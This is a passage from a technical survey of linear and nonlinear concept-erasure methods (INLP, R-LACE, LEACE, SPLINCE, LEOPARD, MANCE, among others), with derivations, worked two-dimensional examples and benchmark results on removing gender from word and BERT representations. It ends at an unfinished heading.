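Let $X$ be the matrix with one representation per row, $y$ the list of labels, and $\theta$ the weights of the regression, with $X$ and $y$ shifted so that their averages are zero. After a projection $P$, the regression's squared error is $\lVert y - XP\theta\rVert^2$. Setting $\theta = 0$ gives an error of $\lVert y\rVert^2$ for any $P$, so no projection can raise the lowest possible error above that value.

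After removing the single direction $X^\top y$, the regression can do no better than predict zero for every text. The entries of this vector are proportional to the covariances between the representation's entries and the label, so once it is removed, no remaining direction has any covariance with the label.

INLP's first round removes a different direction, the weights of the best regression:

$$\theta_1 = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y.$$

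The factor $(X^\top X)^{-1}$ takes account of correlations between the entries. It improves the prediction, but it generally turns the vector away from $X^\top y$. In the two-dimensional example, $X^\top y$ points along (1, 0). The overall covariance matrix, which includes the difference between the groups, is

$$\begin{pmatrix}2 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix},$$

and multiplying (1, 0) by its inverse gives (1, −1), the direction that INLP removed first. The best direction for predicting a concept is therefore not, in general, the best one to remove.

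INLP is optimal for some other objectives, such as partial least squares, a form of regression that looks for the direction with the greatest covariance with the label. That direction is $X^\top y$, so INLP removes it in its first iteration.

Support vector machines have a related weakness, which *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) explains geometrically. If a boundary separates two groups perfectly, its position depends only on the points in each group that are closest to it. Projecting along the direction perpendicular to the boundary closes the gap between these points, but most of the other points may still lie on different sides.

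Haghighatkhah and colleagues also reran the GloVe test on SimLex-999, which compares the closeness of word vectors with people's ratings of how similar the words are. INLP had raised the correlation from 0.373 to 0.489, although a projection can only lose information. They found that the later rounds had improved the score mainly by reducing the number of dimensions, whereas INLP's inventors had suggested that gender was distorting the similarities. Most of the rise came between rounds 8 and 14, when linear classifiers could hardly detect gender any more. Eight rounds of INLP followed by 27 random projections gave almost the same result, 0.486, and 35 random projections alone gave 0.447.

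In other cases the surplus does harm. In *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, Hernandez and Andreas (2021) tried to remove the distinctions between verb forms from BERT's last layer while preserving the distinction between verbs and other words. BERT originally gave verbs a total probability of 0.54 for a gap in a sentence where a verb belonged. Removing a three-dimensional subspace found by another method lowered this to 0.50, but INLP lowered it to 0.38.

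### What the number of rounds means

INLP's inventors took the many rounds as a sign that gender occupies "dozens to hundreds" of directions. This conclusion doesn't follow if removing one direction is enough. In *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) proved that writing the same information in different coordinates can change the number of rounds.

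Their proof uses vectors of the form $(S + aN, N)$, where $S$ and $N$ are independent and normally distributed. The concept is whether $S$ is positive. Removing the first entry always removes the concept, but a version of INLP based on linear regression takes one round if $a$ is zero and two otherwise.

The two-dimensional example behaves the same way. Replacing the first entry with the difference between the two entries loses no information, because adding the second entry back restores the original vector. The shared noise now appears only in the second entry, so the best classifier ignores that entry. A single round then removes the concept and leaves the second entry unchanged.

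The effect can be much larger in more dimensions. Jin and colleagues constructed vectors with eight entries and a target that depends on two directions. Removing one direction at a time took two rounds when the coordinates were only rotated, but when they were also stretched, it took eight rounds in every trial and so deleted the whole space.

A long list of directions is useful for some purposes. Malik and ElSherief (2026), in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation*, ran INLP on two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to find directions that distinguish prompts with an instruction about style or character from prompts without one. They then strengthened or weakened the part of the representation along these directions instead of deleting it. Rescaling it along several directions generally gave more control than adding or subtracting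 a single direction. This result supports using INLP to collect directions that affect behaviour, but it doesn't show how many directions a concept needs.

### Choosing the projection against every classifier

The alternative that Ravfogel and colleagues proposed, relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure or R-LACE, decides in advance how many directions to remove and then looks for the best ones. It treats the problem as a game between a classifier with weights $\theta$ and a projection $P$:

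$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{P}\, L(\theta, P).$$

Here $L(\theta, P)$ is the classifier's total error on the projected vectors, and $P$ can be any projection that removes $k$ directions. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the error and $P$ to increase it. This resembles the adversarial training in CausaLM, except that the encoder stays fixed and the edit can only remove $k$ directions.

For regression, the solution is the direction $X^\top y$. For logistic regression, the team found no formula and had to search. The search is difficult because the average of two projections usually isn't a projection. R-LACE therefore searches a larger set, which contains all symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues (the factors by which they scale certain directions) lie between 0 and 1 and add up to a fixed total. After each step, the algorithm moves $P$ to the nearest matrix in this set. At the end, it converts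 the result to a true projection. In a GloVe run that removed six directions, this conversion changed little because the eigenvalues were already close to 0 or 1.

On the GloVe vectors, removing one direction with R-LACE lowered linear recovery of gender to close to 50%. INLP had not reached that level after removing 20 directions, and removing up to ten principal components of the hand-picked pairs made no significant difference. The results on the biographies were similar. The next table shows the figures for BERT without further training. The researchers first reduced BERT's vectors to 300 entries, so the starting values differ from those in the original INLP test.

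| Method | Directions removed | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on professions | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% | 0.145 |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% | 0.137 |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% | 0.099 |
| R-LACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% | 0.109 |
| R-LACE | 100 | 52.8% | 77.3% | 0.102 |

Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time. Removing one direction with R-LACE hides gender from linear classifiers as well as removing 100 with INLP, and it lowers accuracy on professions by 0.3 percentage points instead of 7.2. The number of directions doesn't fully explain INLP's larger drop, because removing 100 with R-LACE lowers accuracy by only 1.9 points. INLP chooses all its directions for their ability to predict gender, and in this collection such directions probably help predict professions too.

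The advantage nearly disappears if BERT is first trained further to predict professions. Removing INLP's 100 directions then lowers profession accuracy by only 0.1 points. In that setting, R-LACE reduced the accuracy of predicting gender from 96.9% to 54.6%, but the gap fell only from 0.123 to 0.117, so hiding gender from linear classifiers does not guarantee equal treatment.

Gradient reversal did much worse in the same experiment. The adversary's accuracy fell below 55% during training, but new classifiers recovered gender from the finished vectors more than 99% of the time.

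After R-LACE edited the GloVe vectors, nonlinear classifiers could still recover gender with over 90% accuracy. R-LACE's training also doesn't converge smoothly, and alternating between updates to the projection and the classifier isn't guaranteed to find the best projection. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore regularly froze the projection, trained a classifier against it until it stopped improving, and kept the projection that gave the highest classifier error. This worked in all their experiments, but finding a single direction in the GloVe vectors took 50,000 training steps.

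## Removing all linear traces in one step: mean projection and LEACE

Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that linear classifiers can learn a concept from a representation only if the average vector differs between the concept's values. For a concept with two values, the direction to remove is therefore the difference between the two averages, so R-LACE's long search for the best direction is unnecessary. This holds for logistic regression as well as for least squares.

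### The equal-means theorem

Let $X$ be the representation of a random text and $Z$ the value of the concept. A linear predictor computes scores $WX+b$, and a loss $L$ measures how badly the scores fit $Z$. If the weights $W$ are all zero, the predictor is constant: it ignores the text and always outputs $b$. The representation linearly guards the concept if no linear predictor achieves a lower average loss than the best constant one:

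$$\inf_{W,b}\,\mathbb{E}[L(WX+b,\,Z)]=\inf_{b}\,\mathbb{E}[L(b,\,Z)].$$

This has to hold for every convex loss, meaning one where the loss at the average of several scores is never higher than the average of the losses at those scores. Logistic regression, least squares and support vector machines all use convex losses.

The theorem states that three conditions are equivalent:

1. The representation linearly guards the concept.
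2. The mean vector is the same for every value of the concept.
3. Every entry of the representation has zero covariance with the concept's label.

Equal means imply guardedness because the loss is convex. For any linear predictor, the average loss over the texts with one value of the concept is at least the loss at their average score. This score is $W\mu+b$, where $\mu$ is the mean vector of those texts. If $\mu$ is the same for every value, so is the average score, and a constant predictor that always outputs that score does at least as well as the original predictor.

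For the other direction, logistic regression is enough. Suppose the concept has two values, coded 0 and 1, and a share $p$ of the texts has the value 1. The best constant predictor gives every text the probability $p$. Starting from this predictor, the rate at which the average loss changes with the weights is

$$\mathbb{E}[(p-Z)X]=-\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z).$$

If an entry had non-zero covariance with the label, a linear predictor could achieve a lower loss than the best constant predictor by giving that entry a small weight with the same sign as the covariance. Guardedness rules this out, so it implies zero covariance.

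It remains to connect the covariance with the means. Writing $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ for the mean vectors of the two groups,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)=p(1-p)(\mu_1-\mu_0).$$

Since $p$ is neither 0 nor 1, the covariance is zero exactly when the means are equal. If the concept has more than two values, the same argument applies to each value separately, using a label that is 1 for texts with that value and 0 for the rest.

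A linear classifier can still predict the group accurately from a linearly guarded representation, because the theorem is about losses rather than accuracy. Suppose a representation has a single entry, which is 0 for every text in one group. In the other, equally large group, it is 1 for 90% of the texts and −9 for the remaining 10%. Both means are 0, so the representation linearly guards the group, but a classifier that puts the boundary at 0.5 is right 95% of the time. Logistic regression would not find this boundary, because the texts at −9 would add too much to the loss, but a method that maximised accuracy directly could. Haghighatkhah and colleagues define guardedness by accuracy, so this representation would not count as guarded under their definition.

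### Mean projection

Their method, mean projection, removes the difference between the class means, $\delta=\mu_1-\mu_0$, using INLP's projection formula with $\delta$ in place of the classifier's weights. After this projection, the class means coincide. Erasing a concept with $k$ values requires removing at most $k-1$ directions. Since $\delta$ is proportional to the covariance between the representations and the label, it is also the direction $X^\top y$ that Ravfogel and colleagues had found to be optimal for linear regression.

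In the two-dimensional example, the group means are (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0), so $\delta$ is (1, 0). Mean projection sends $(x_1,x_2)$ to $(0,x_2)$. INLP needed two rounds on the same data and erased both entries.

Removing one direction is enough because every useful linear classifier depends on it. EleutherAI, the non-profit research group behind LEACE, proved that any linear predictor that beats the best constant prediction has a weight vector with a positive inner product with $\delta$. This holds for any convex loss that falls as the score moves towards the correct value. In the example, the best classifier has weights along (1, −1), and others might use (1, 0) or (1, 3), but the first weight must be positive. Conversely, any weight vector with a positive first entry can beat the best constant prediction with suitable rescaling and a bias term.

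Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated the GloVe experiment with three classes of words: male, female and neutral. After mean projection removed two directions, a linear classifier had 34.1% accuracy, compared with 34.9% after INLP and 33.3% for guessing. Nonlinear classifiers still recovered gender with 81.6% accuracy after mean projection and 85.0% after INLP. Mean projection didn't change the correlation between the embeddings' word similarities and people's similarity ratings, which INLP had raised.

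A few extreme points can pull a mean away from most of its group, and mean projection may then leave the groups easy to separate, as in the example with the texts at −9. Haghighatkhah and colleagues also propose replacing each mean with a Tukey median, a point chosen so that every hyperplane through it has as many of the group's points as possible on each side. They prove that after this projection every linear classifier makes at least $n/(d+1)$ errors, for groups of $n$ points with $d$ entries each. This guarantee is weak in practice, since it ensures only 25 errors for groups of 7,500 words with 300 entries each. No projection along a single direction can guarantee substantially more errors in the worst case, and Tukey medians take a lot of computation in many dimensions. Haghighatkhah and colleagues recommend the ordinary mean.

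### A smaller edit

Mean projection equalises the means, but it usually changes the vectors more than it has to. For a concept with two values, and with the overall mean shifted to zero, consider edits of the form

$$x'=x-(a\cdot x)\,\delta.$$

The vector $a$ determines how much to subtract from each text's representation, and $\delta$ is the direction of the subtraction. The edit changes the difference between the means from $\delta$ to $(1-a\cdot\delta)\,\delta$, so the means become equal exactly when $a\cdot\delta=1$. Mean projection uses $a=\delta/(\delta\cdot\delta)$, but many other choices of $a$ satisfy this condition.

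The mean squared change is the variance of $a\cdot x$ multiplied by the squared length of $\delta$. The smallest edit therefore uses the score with the lowest variance among those with $a\cdot\delta=1$. If $\Sigma_{XX}$ is the covariance matrix of the representation, the solution is

$$a=\frac{\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}\delta}{\delta^\top\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}\delta}.$$

Apart from scale, these are the weights of the best linear regression, the same ones that INLP removes in its first round. INLP uses the weights to measure how much to subtract and also subtracts along them, which leaves the means unequal. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) measures the amount in the same way but subtracts along $\delta$ instead.

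In the example, where the entries have variances 2 and 1 and covariance 1, $a$ is (1, −1). The score is therefore $x_1-x_2$, and LEACE subtracts it from the first entry, so $(x_1,x_2)$ becomes $(x_2,x_2)$. For instance, the point (3, 1) has a score of 2 and becomes (1, 1). The mean squared change is the variance of $x_1-x_2$, which is 1, while for mean projection it is the variance of $x_1$, which is 2.

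LEACE is a projection, since applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once, but it is oblique: it doesn't move points at right angles to the line on which they land. This may seem to contradict the fact that an orthogonal projection takes each point to the nearest point of a subspace. That fact applies once someone has chosen the subspace. For an edit $Px+b$, the covariance with the label becomes $P\Sigma_{XZ}$, where $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is the original covariance. Guardedness therefore requires

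$$P\,\Sigma_{XZ}=0.$$

This condition determines which directions the edit must collapse, but not where the points land. Mean projection moves them to the vertical axis. LEACE moves them to the diagonal, which is closer to their original positions on average because the two entries are correlated. The second entry contains no information about the group but some about the first entry, so LEACE can replace the first entry with its best linear estimate from the second.

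### The general formula

For a concept with any number of values, Belrose and colleagues proved that the smallest affine edit is

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}}W\,(x-\mathbb{E}[X]).$$

Here $W=(\Sigma_{XX}^{1/2})^{+}$ is the whitening matrix, the superscript $+$ denotes the pseudoinverse (the ordinary inverse if one exists), and $P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}}$ is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of $W\Sigma_{XZ}$. The formula amounts to three steps:

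1. Subtract the mean and multiply by $W$, so that every entry has variance 1 and no two entries are correlated.
2. Remove the directions that are correlated with the concept by an orthogonal projection.
3. Undo the whitening and add the mean back.

Whitening makes the orthogonal projection the right tool, because scores computed along perpendicular directions are then uncorrelated. Removing the concept's directions leaves everything uncorrelated with them untouched. In the example,

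$$W=\frac{1}{\sqrt5}\begin{pmatrix}2 & -1\\ -1 & 3\end{pmatrix}.$$

Whitening sends the point (3, 1) to $(5,0)/\sqrt5$ and the mean difference to $(2,-1)/\sqrt5$. Removing the point's component along the whitened mean difference leaves $(1,2)/\sqrt5$, and undoing the whitening gives (1, 1) again.

The solution doesn't depend on how we weight the entries when measuring the size of an edit. Each entry of the edited vector is the best estimate of the original entry from whatever is uncorrelated with the concept. Finding each estimate is a separate regression problem, so giving one entry more weight doesn't change the best answer for any of them.

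Of the methods tested on BERT's vectors for the biographies, only LEACE reduced logistic regression to chance at predicting gender with a small edit. R-LACE came close but was about a hundred times slower. After LEACE, accuracy at predicting professions fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap in true positive rates fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When Belrose and colleagues refitted the profession classifier to the edited vectors, its accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158. Most of the reduction in the gap therefore depended on keeping the old classifier.

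An oblique projection can also lengthen a vector, as when LEACE sends (0, 2) to (2, 2). When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to every layer of large language models, the vectors at some layers grew until the computation failed. They solved this by using a weighted average of LEACE's matrix and an orthogonal projection matrix. Both matrices satisfy $P\Sigma_{XZ}=0$, so their average does too.

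Guardedness is guaranteed only on the data used to estimate the means and covariances. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, applied LEACE to vectors that four image models computed from photographs of faces. They measured recovery by the probability that a classifier ranks a random image with the attribute above one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. Linear classifiers scored exactly 0.5 on the data used for fitting, as the theorem requires, but between 0.538 and 0.554 on new faces. The difference between the means that remains on new data grows with the number of entries in the vectors and shrinks with the number of examples used for fitting, so LEACE needs many more texts than the vectors have entries.

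### Using the label of each text

LEACE needs labels only for fitting, and afterwards one can apply it to texts whose labels nobody knows. If the label $z$ of every text is available, Oracle LEACE makes a smaller edit:

$$x'=x-\Sigma_{XZ}\Sigma_{ZZ}^{+}(z-\mathbb{E}[Z]).$$

This method uses linear regression to predict the representation from the concept label, the reverse of the usual direction, and subtracts the part of $x$ that the label predicts. For a concept with two values, the formula reduces to $x'=x+(p-z)\delta$, which shifts every representation in a group by the same amount so that the group's mean equals the overall mean. If the groups are the same size, each moves by half the difference between their means.

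In the example, the point (3, 1) becomes (2.5, 1) if it belongs to the group with the higher mean and (3.5, 1) if it belongs to the other.

| Method | $(x_1,x_2)$ becomes | (3, 1) becomes | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 3 |
| Mean projection | $(0,x_2)$ | (0, 1) | 2 |
| LEACE | $(x_2,x_2)$ | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Oracle LEACE | $(x_1\mp0.5,\;x_2)$ | (2.5, 1) or (3.5, 1) | 0.25 |

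The choice of method matters when the edit serves as an explanation, because methods that remove every linear trace of a concept can still give very different effects for the same text. Take a head whose score is the first entry. For the point (3, 1), mean projection lowers the score by 3, LEACE by 2 and Oracle LEACE by 0.5 if the point belongs to the group with the higher mean. On average, all three lower the score by 0.5 in that group and raise it by 0.5 in the other, because each method moves both group means to the same point. With a linear head, group averages are therefore much safer to report than effects on single texts.

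Oracle LEACE's edit depends on the label, so it can encode the label in the vector. Suppose an entry is 1 for 60% of the women's biographies and 40% of the men's, and 0 for the rest. With equal numbers of women and men, guessing the gender from this entry is right 60% of the time. Oracle LEACE subtracts 0.1 for women and adds 0.1 for men. Both means are now 0.5, but the women's values are 0.9 and −0.1 and the men's are 1.1 and 0.1, so a nonlinear classifier can identify the gender every time.

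EleutherAI observed this effect in preliminary experiments, where neural networks trained from scratch on such vectors often predicted the concept better than networks trained on the original vectors. EleutherAI advises using Oracle LEACE only with a frozen model, which can't adapt to the artefacts. LEACE avoids this problem because applying the same function to every text can't add information about the label.

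### Preserving the covariance with the task

LEACE keeps the total change small without regard to which information is useful, so accuracy on professions suffers if gender helps to predict them. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, propose a method called SPLINCE that protects the task. It looks for the smallest edit that satisfies two conditions,

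$$P\,\Sigma_{XZ}=0\quad\text{and}\quad P\,\Sigma_{XY}=\Sigma_{XY},$$

where $Y$ is the task label and $\Sigma_{XY}$ its covariance with the representation.

When the concept and the task label each have two values, SPLINCE has the same form as before, $x-(a\cdot x)\delta$, but also requires $a\cdot\Sigma_{XY}=0$. The score $a\cdot x$, which sets how much to subtract, is then uncorrelated with the task label, so the subtraction doesn't change the covariance between the representation and the label.

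Suppose the covariances of the two entries in the example with the task label are in the ratio 2 to 1. LEACE changes this ratio to 1 to 1 by halving the covariance of the first entry. SPLINCE preserves it by using $a=(1,-2)$, which sends $(x_1,x_2)$ to $(2x_2,x_2)$ and the point (3, 1) to (2, 1). The mean squared change is 2, twice that of LEACE. If the ratio were 10 to 1, SPLINCE would send $(x_1,x_2)$ to $(10x_2,x_2)$, and the mean squared change would be 82. The closer the task's direction is to the concept's, the more SPLINCE has to amplify the remaining information to replace what it removed. When the two directions coincide, no edit can both remove the concept's covariance and preserve the task's.

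The benefit also depends on whether the head is retrained. After mean projection, LEACE or SPLINCE, only a multiple of $x_2$ remains in the example, so a new linear head can compute the same scores after any of the three. Holstege and colleagues prove that, in general, projections that flatten the same directions lead to identical predictions once one retrains a linear head to its optimum without penalising large weights. He and colleagues found differences of at most 0.009 between SPLINCE and LEACE for retrained linear classifiers, on the same scale as before. SPLINCE therefore matters mainly when the head stays fixed, as it does in most explanations.

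With a fixed linear head, however, SPLINCE doesn't change the covariance between the head's score and the task label, even if the head was using gender to predict professions. A small loss of accuracy after SPLINCE is therefore weak evidence that the head doesn't rely on gender.

### When the concept and the task are correlated

He and colleagues proved that no eraser can avoid a conflict when the concept and the task are associated. If a representation linearly guards the concept but still carries a linear signal about the task, linear predictors can still use it to predict the concept within at least one task group.

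Suppose that 80% of the women in a collection are nurses and 20% are surgeons, while for men the shares are reversed. Suppose also that a score is 1 point higher for nurses than for surgeons of the same gender. If gender made no difference within a profession, women would score 0.6 points higher than men on average because more of them are nurses. Guardedness requires the two averages to be equal, so women must score 0.6 points lower than men in the same profession, for example 0.4 for female nurses and 1 for male nurses. The average score then no longer differs by gender across the whole collection, but it does among nurses, in the opposite direction to the gap that was removed.

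The same shift makes some people harder to classify. With female surgeons at −0.6 and male surgeons at 0, a female nurse is only 0.4 points above a male surgeon, while a male nurse is 1.6 points above a female surgeon. Nurses and surgeons become difficult to separate when they fit the gender stereotype and easy to separate when they don't.

SPLINCE always runs into this conflict when the concept and the task are associated, because it is designed to preserve the task signal. LEACE does too, unless it removes the task signal completely. A study by He and colleagues demonstrated the consequences on chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the concept was the presence of a chest tube. A lung had collapsed in about 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. LEACE lowered a linear classifier's score for detecting collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731. Yet among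 patients with the same diagnosis, a linear classifier that also received the diagnosis could still detect the tube with a score of 0.606.

One response is to separate the concept from the task before erasing the concept. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measure the overlap between the two as the share of the task's recoverability that is lost when LEACE removes the concept. They then train a transformation of the vectors to reduce that overlap. Applying the transformation before existing erasers raised accuracy in the worst-served group by an average of 21.9 points, and about as much of the concept remained as when the erasers were used alone.

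He and colleagues instead propose task-conditional LEACE, which uses the same formula but removes the covariance with the concept within each task group, not across the whole collection. On the X-rays, it kept the score for collapsed lungs at 0.865. When they fitted the erasers on the same images they tested, a linear classifier detected the tube within the two diagnosis groups with scores of 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE, and 0.502 and 0.483 after the variant. For the biographies, the variant would equalise the mean representations of men and women among nurses and among surgeons separately. Linear classifiers could still predict gender across the collection, but only because profession predicts it.

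## What linear removal leaves behind, and nonlinear removal

Two groups can have the same mean and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose the vectors of men's biographies are spread evenly over a disc of radius 1 around the origin, and those of women's biographies are spread evenly along a ring of radius 3 around it. Both means are at the origin, so the representation already linearly guards gender, and LEACE leaves every vector where it is. But a nonlinear classifier can still identify the gender every time from a vector's distance to the origin.

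A neural network with four hidden units can separate the disc from the ring perfectly. The units compute $\max(0,x_1)$, $\max(0,-x_1)$, $\max(0,x_2)$ and $\max(0,-x_2)$, which sum to $|x_1|+|x_2|$. This sum is at most 1.42 inside the disc and at least 3 on the ring, so a threshold of 2 is enough.

The layers above an edit are usually nonlinear, so they can use information that linear removal leaves behind. If a vector encodes gender only nonlinearly, LEACE changes neither the vector nor the prediction, and the estimated effect of gender is zero even if the model relies entirely on gender. Real representations do retain such information. A small network recovered gender from word vectors after INLP, and in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) recovered it with over 99% accuracy after linear removal. However, a model may not use what is left. In their work on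 R-LACE, Ravfogel and colleagues found that linear removal also reduced bias in deep nonlinear classifiers.

### Leaks through a linear head

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, proved that linear removal at the last layer is enough when the linear head that follows has two classes, under one restriction, but can fail when the head has more. Earlier work on INLP and amnesic probing had relied on the argument that linear removal is enough at this layer because only a linear head follows it.

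With two classes, a linear head's prediction depends only on which side of a boundary the vector is on. Someone guessing gender from the prediction can match one class to men and the other to women, do the reverse, or ignore the prediction. Each of these strategies is a linear classifier on the vector, so if no linear classifier beats guessing without the vector, the prediction can't help either. If the two genders are equally common and no linear classifier identifies gender with accuracy above $1/2 + \varepsilon$, the shares of men and women that the head assigns to a class differ by at most $2\varepsilon$.

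The restricted classifiers may output only two fixed probabilities, so only the side of the boundary a point falls on matters. The disc and the ring don't meet this stricter standard. Only women lie beyond the line $x_1=1$, so if the groups are equal in size, a classifier that uses this line is right about 70% of the time.

Suppose the women's vectors cluster around (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the men's around (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both means are again at the origin. A head with four classes and the weight vectors (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1) predicts which quadrant a vector is in, and the quadrant reveals the gender. Each score is a linear function of the vector, but choosing the highest score is not linear. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that a head whose predictions reveal the concept exists whenever linear boundaries divide the space into regions that each contain only one value of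 the concept.

They then removed gender from BERT's vectors for the biographies with R-LACE. When a head chose between two professions, its predictions revealed little about gender. But when they trained heads to reveal as much about gender as possible, four to eight classes were enough to recover it almost perfectly. These heads had no other task, so the experiment doesn't show how much an ordinary profession classifier reveals. Still, the biography classifier has 28 classes and a language model chooses among thousands of words, so linear removal at the last layer doesn't guarantee predictions independent of the concept.

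### Making the groups indistinguishable

To defeat every possible classifier, an edit has to give the vectors the same distribution in each group. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* moves toward this by extending R-LACE to curved boundaries. It computes features from each vector, such as squares and products of its entries, and removes a direction from the features instead of from the vector. In the disc and ring example, $x_1^2+x_2^2$ is 9 on the ring and at most 1 in the disc, so the groups' average features differ and a linear method can find the difference. A kernel function computes inner products between feature vectors without listing the features, so there can even be infinitely many. A neural network then learns to produce ordinary vectors whose features match the edited ones.

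The edit hid gender from classifiers that used the same kernel, but classifiers with other kernels could still recover it. To see why, suppose a representation has a single entry. In one group, the entry is −1 or 1, equally often. In the other, it is 0 half the time and $\sqrt2$ or $-\sqrt2$ a quarter of the time each. The entry averages 0 and its square averages 1 in both groups, so removal based on the entry and its square detects no difference, even though the groups have no values in common.

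Rate-distortion methods use the number of bits needed to record a set of vectors to a given precision, which grows as the vectors spread out. FaRM (2022) trains a neural network to spread out the vectors of texts that share a value of the concept, so that these vectors are no longer similar. *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization* (2023) introduced a kernel version, KRaM. Both methods can also handle concepts with continuous values.

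These methods hide much more of a concept than linear ones do, but not all of it. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) tested FaRM, KRaM and three other methods on the biographies and on two tasks with tweets. Even after the most effective of these methods, nonlinear classifiers predicted the concept 8 to 14 percentage points more accurately than guessing. Their own method, Obliviator, trains a series of networks to minimise a kernel measure of dependence called HSIC, which is zero only if the representation and the concept are independent. It brought the classifiers' accuracy close to chance on all three tasks.

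LEOPARD, from Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, compares the groups' distributions directly but edits the vectors with an ordinary orthogonal projection, $P=UU^\top$. The matrix $U$ has $r$ columns, where $r$ is the number of dimensions to keep. Training minimises

$$\gamma\,\lVert U^\top U-I\rVert_F^2+\mathrm{MMD}^2 .$$

The first term, with weight $\gamma$, keeps $UU^\top$ close to a true projection. The second is the squared maximum mean discrepancy between the groups after projection:

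$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)].$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are projected vectors from one group, $y$ and $y'$ are from the other, and $k$ is a similarity score that falls from 1 towards 0 as two vectors move apart. The discrepancy is positive if vectors are more similar within groups than between them. LEOPARD uses a Gaussian kernel, for which the discrepancy is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

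In practice, this objective removes strong linear signals poorly. Saillenfest and Lemberger therefore recommend a cascaded version, which first equalises the means with an orthogonal form of LEACE. They tested it on BERT's vectors for the biographies, using nonlinear classifiers to predict gender and profession.

| Method | Dimensions kept | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on professions |
|---|---|---|---|
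| None | 768 | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | – | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | – | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD, cascaded | 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, cascaded | 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Guessing | – | 53.5% | 33.5% |

With 150 dimensions, LEOPARD hides gender about as well as KRaM and keeps 14 points more accuracy in predicting professions. FaRM and KRaM hide gender better by a second measure, which also counts the effort a classifier needs to learn it. They also do better at removing race from representations of tweets, after which classifiers recover race with 53.7% accuracy and sentiment with 73.9%. LEOPARD keeps only 15 dimensions there and still does worse on both, with 57.2% accuracy for race and 70.2% for sentiment.

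LEOPARD's weakness comes from using a projection. The disc and the ring have different distributions when projected onto any line through the origin, so LEOPARD would have to delete both dimensions to make them match. Saillenfest and Lemberger acknowledge that erasing nonlinearly encoded concepts can require removing a large subspace.

### Keeping edits close to natural vectors

A projection that deletes 618 of BERT's 768 dimensions can produce vectors unlike any that the head encountered in training. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, try to prevent this. They assume that natural vectors lie near a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the whole space, and that edits along this surface do less damage to other concepts. Their method repeats four steps:

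1. Train a small neural network to predict the concept from the current vectors.
2. For each vector, find the nearest unedited vectors and the main directions in which they vary.
3. Compute the direction in which the network's prediction changes fastest, and keep only the part that lies along those main directions, giving more weight to directions with more variation.
4. Reduce the vector's component along the resulting direction.

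If $\hat u$ is this direction, scaled to length 1, the last step is

$$x'=x-\lambda\,(x\cdot\hat u)\,\hat u,\qquad \lambda=\min\!\left(\lambda_{\max},\;\frac{\varepsilon\,\rho}{|x\cdot\hat u|}\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the average distance to the neighbours. No vector moves further than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of that distance in one round. The network is retrained from scratch only every eighth round, to save time. Unlike LEOPARD, MANCE doesn't minimise one overall measure of the difference between the groups.

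The best version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and then a projection that reduces the largest differences between the groups' covariances. Avitan and colleagues tested it in 119 settings. In 39, they removed sycophancy, gender or safety from the vectors of 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. The other 80 concerned attributes of faces in photographs. The researchers limited how far accuracy on a control concept, such as profession, could fall. They then measured how far a new nonlinear classifier's accuracy was from the accuracy of always guessing the most common value.

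In the text settings, with a limit of one point on the control concept, this distance was 19.1 points after LEACE alone and 1.5 points after LEACE followed by MANCE. With a limit of three points, MANCE++ came within half a point of guessing in 32 of the 39 settings, and Obliviator did so in 13. The difference was greatest for gender, which is strongly correlated with profession. For gender, with a limit of five points, MANCE++ came within half a point of guessing on 12 of the 13 models and Obliviator on none.

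These figures probably make the iterative methods look somewhat better than they are, because Avitan and colleagues chose each method's best round by its score on the test data. The evidence for the manifold assumption is also less direct than it looks, because the version without the restriction to natural directions also replaced the individual step sizes with a single one. The classifier remained 6 to 10 points above guessing in that version, but either change could have contributed to the difference.

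Removing a concept can also conflict with staying near natural vectors. If every natural vector reveals the gender, as in the disc and ring example, no natural vector is neutral. An edit must then either leave the manifold or move some vectors into the other group's region. Explaining an existing head requires vectors of the original length, which MANCE and LEOPARD at least produce. Avitan and colleagues point out that Obliviator may not, in which case one can't put its output back into the model.

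### What complete removal costs

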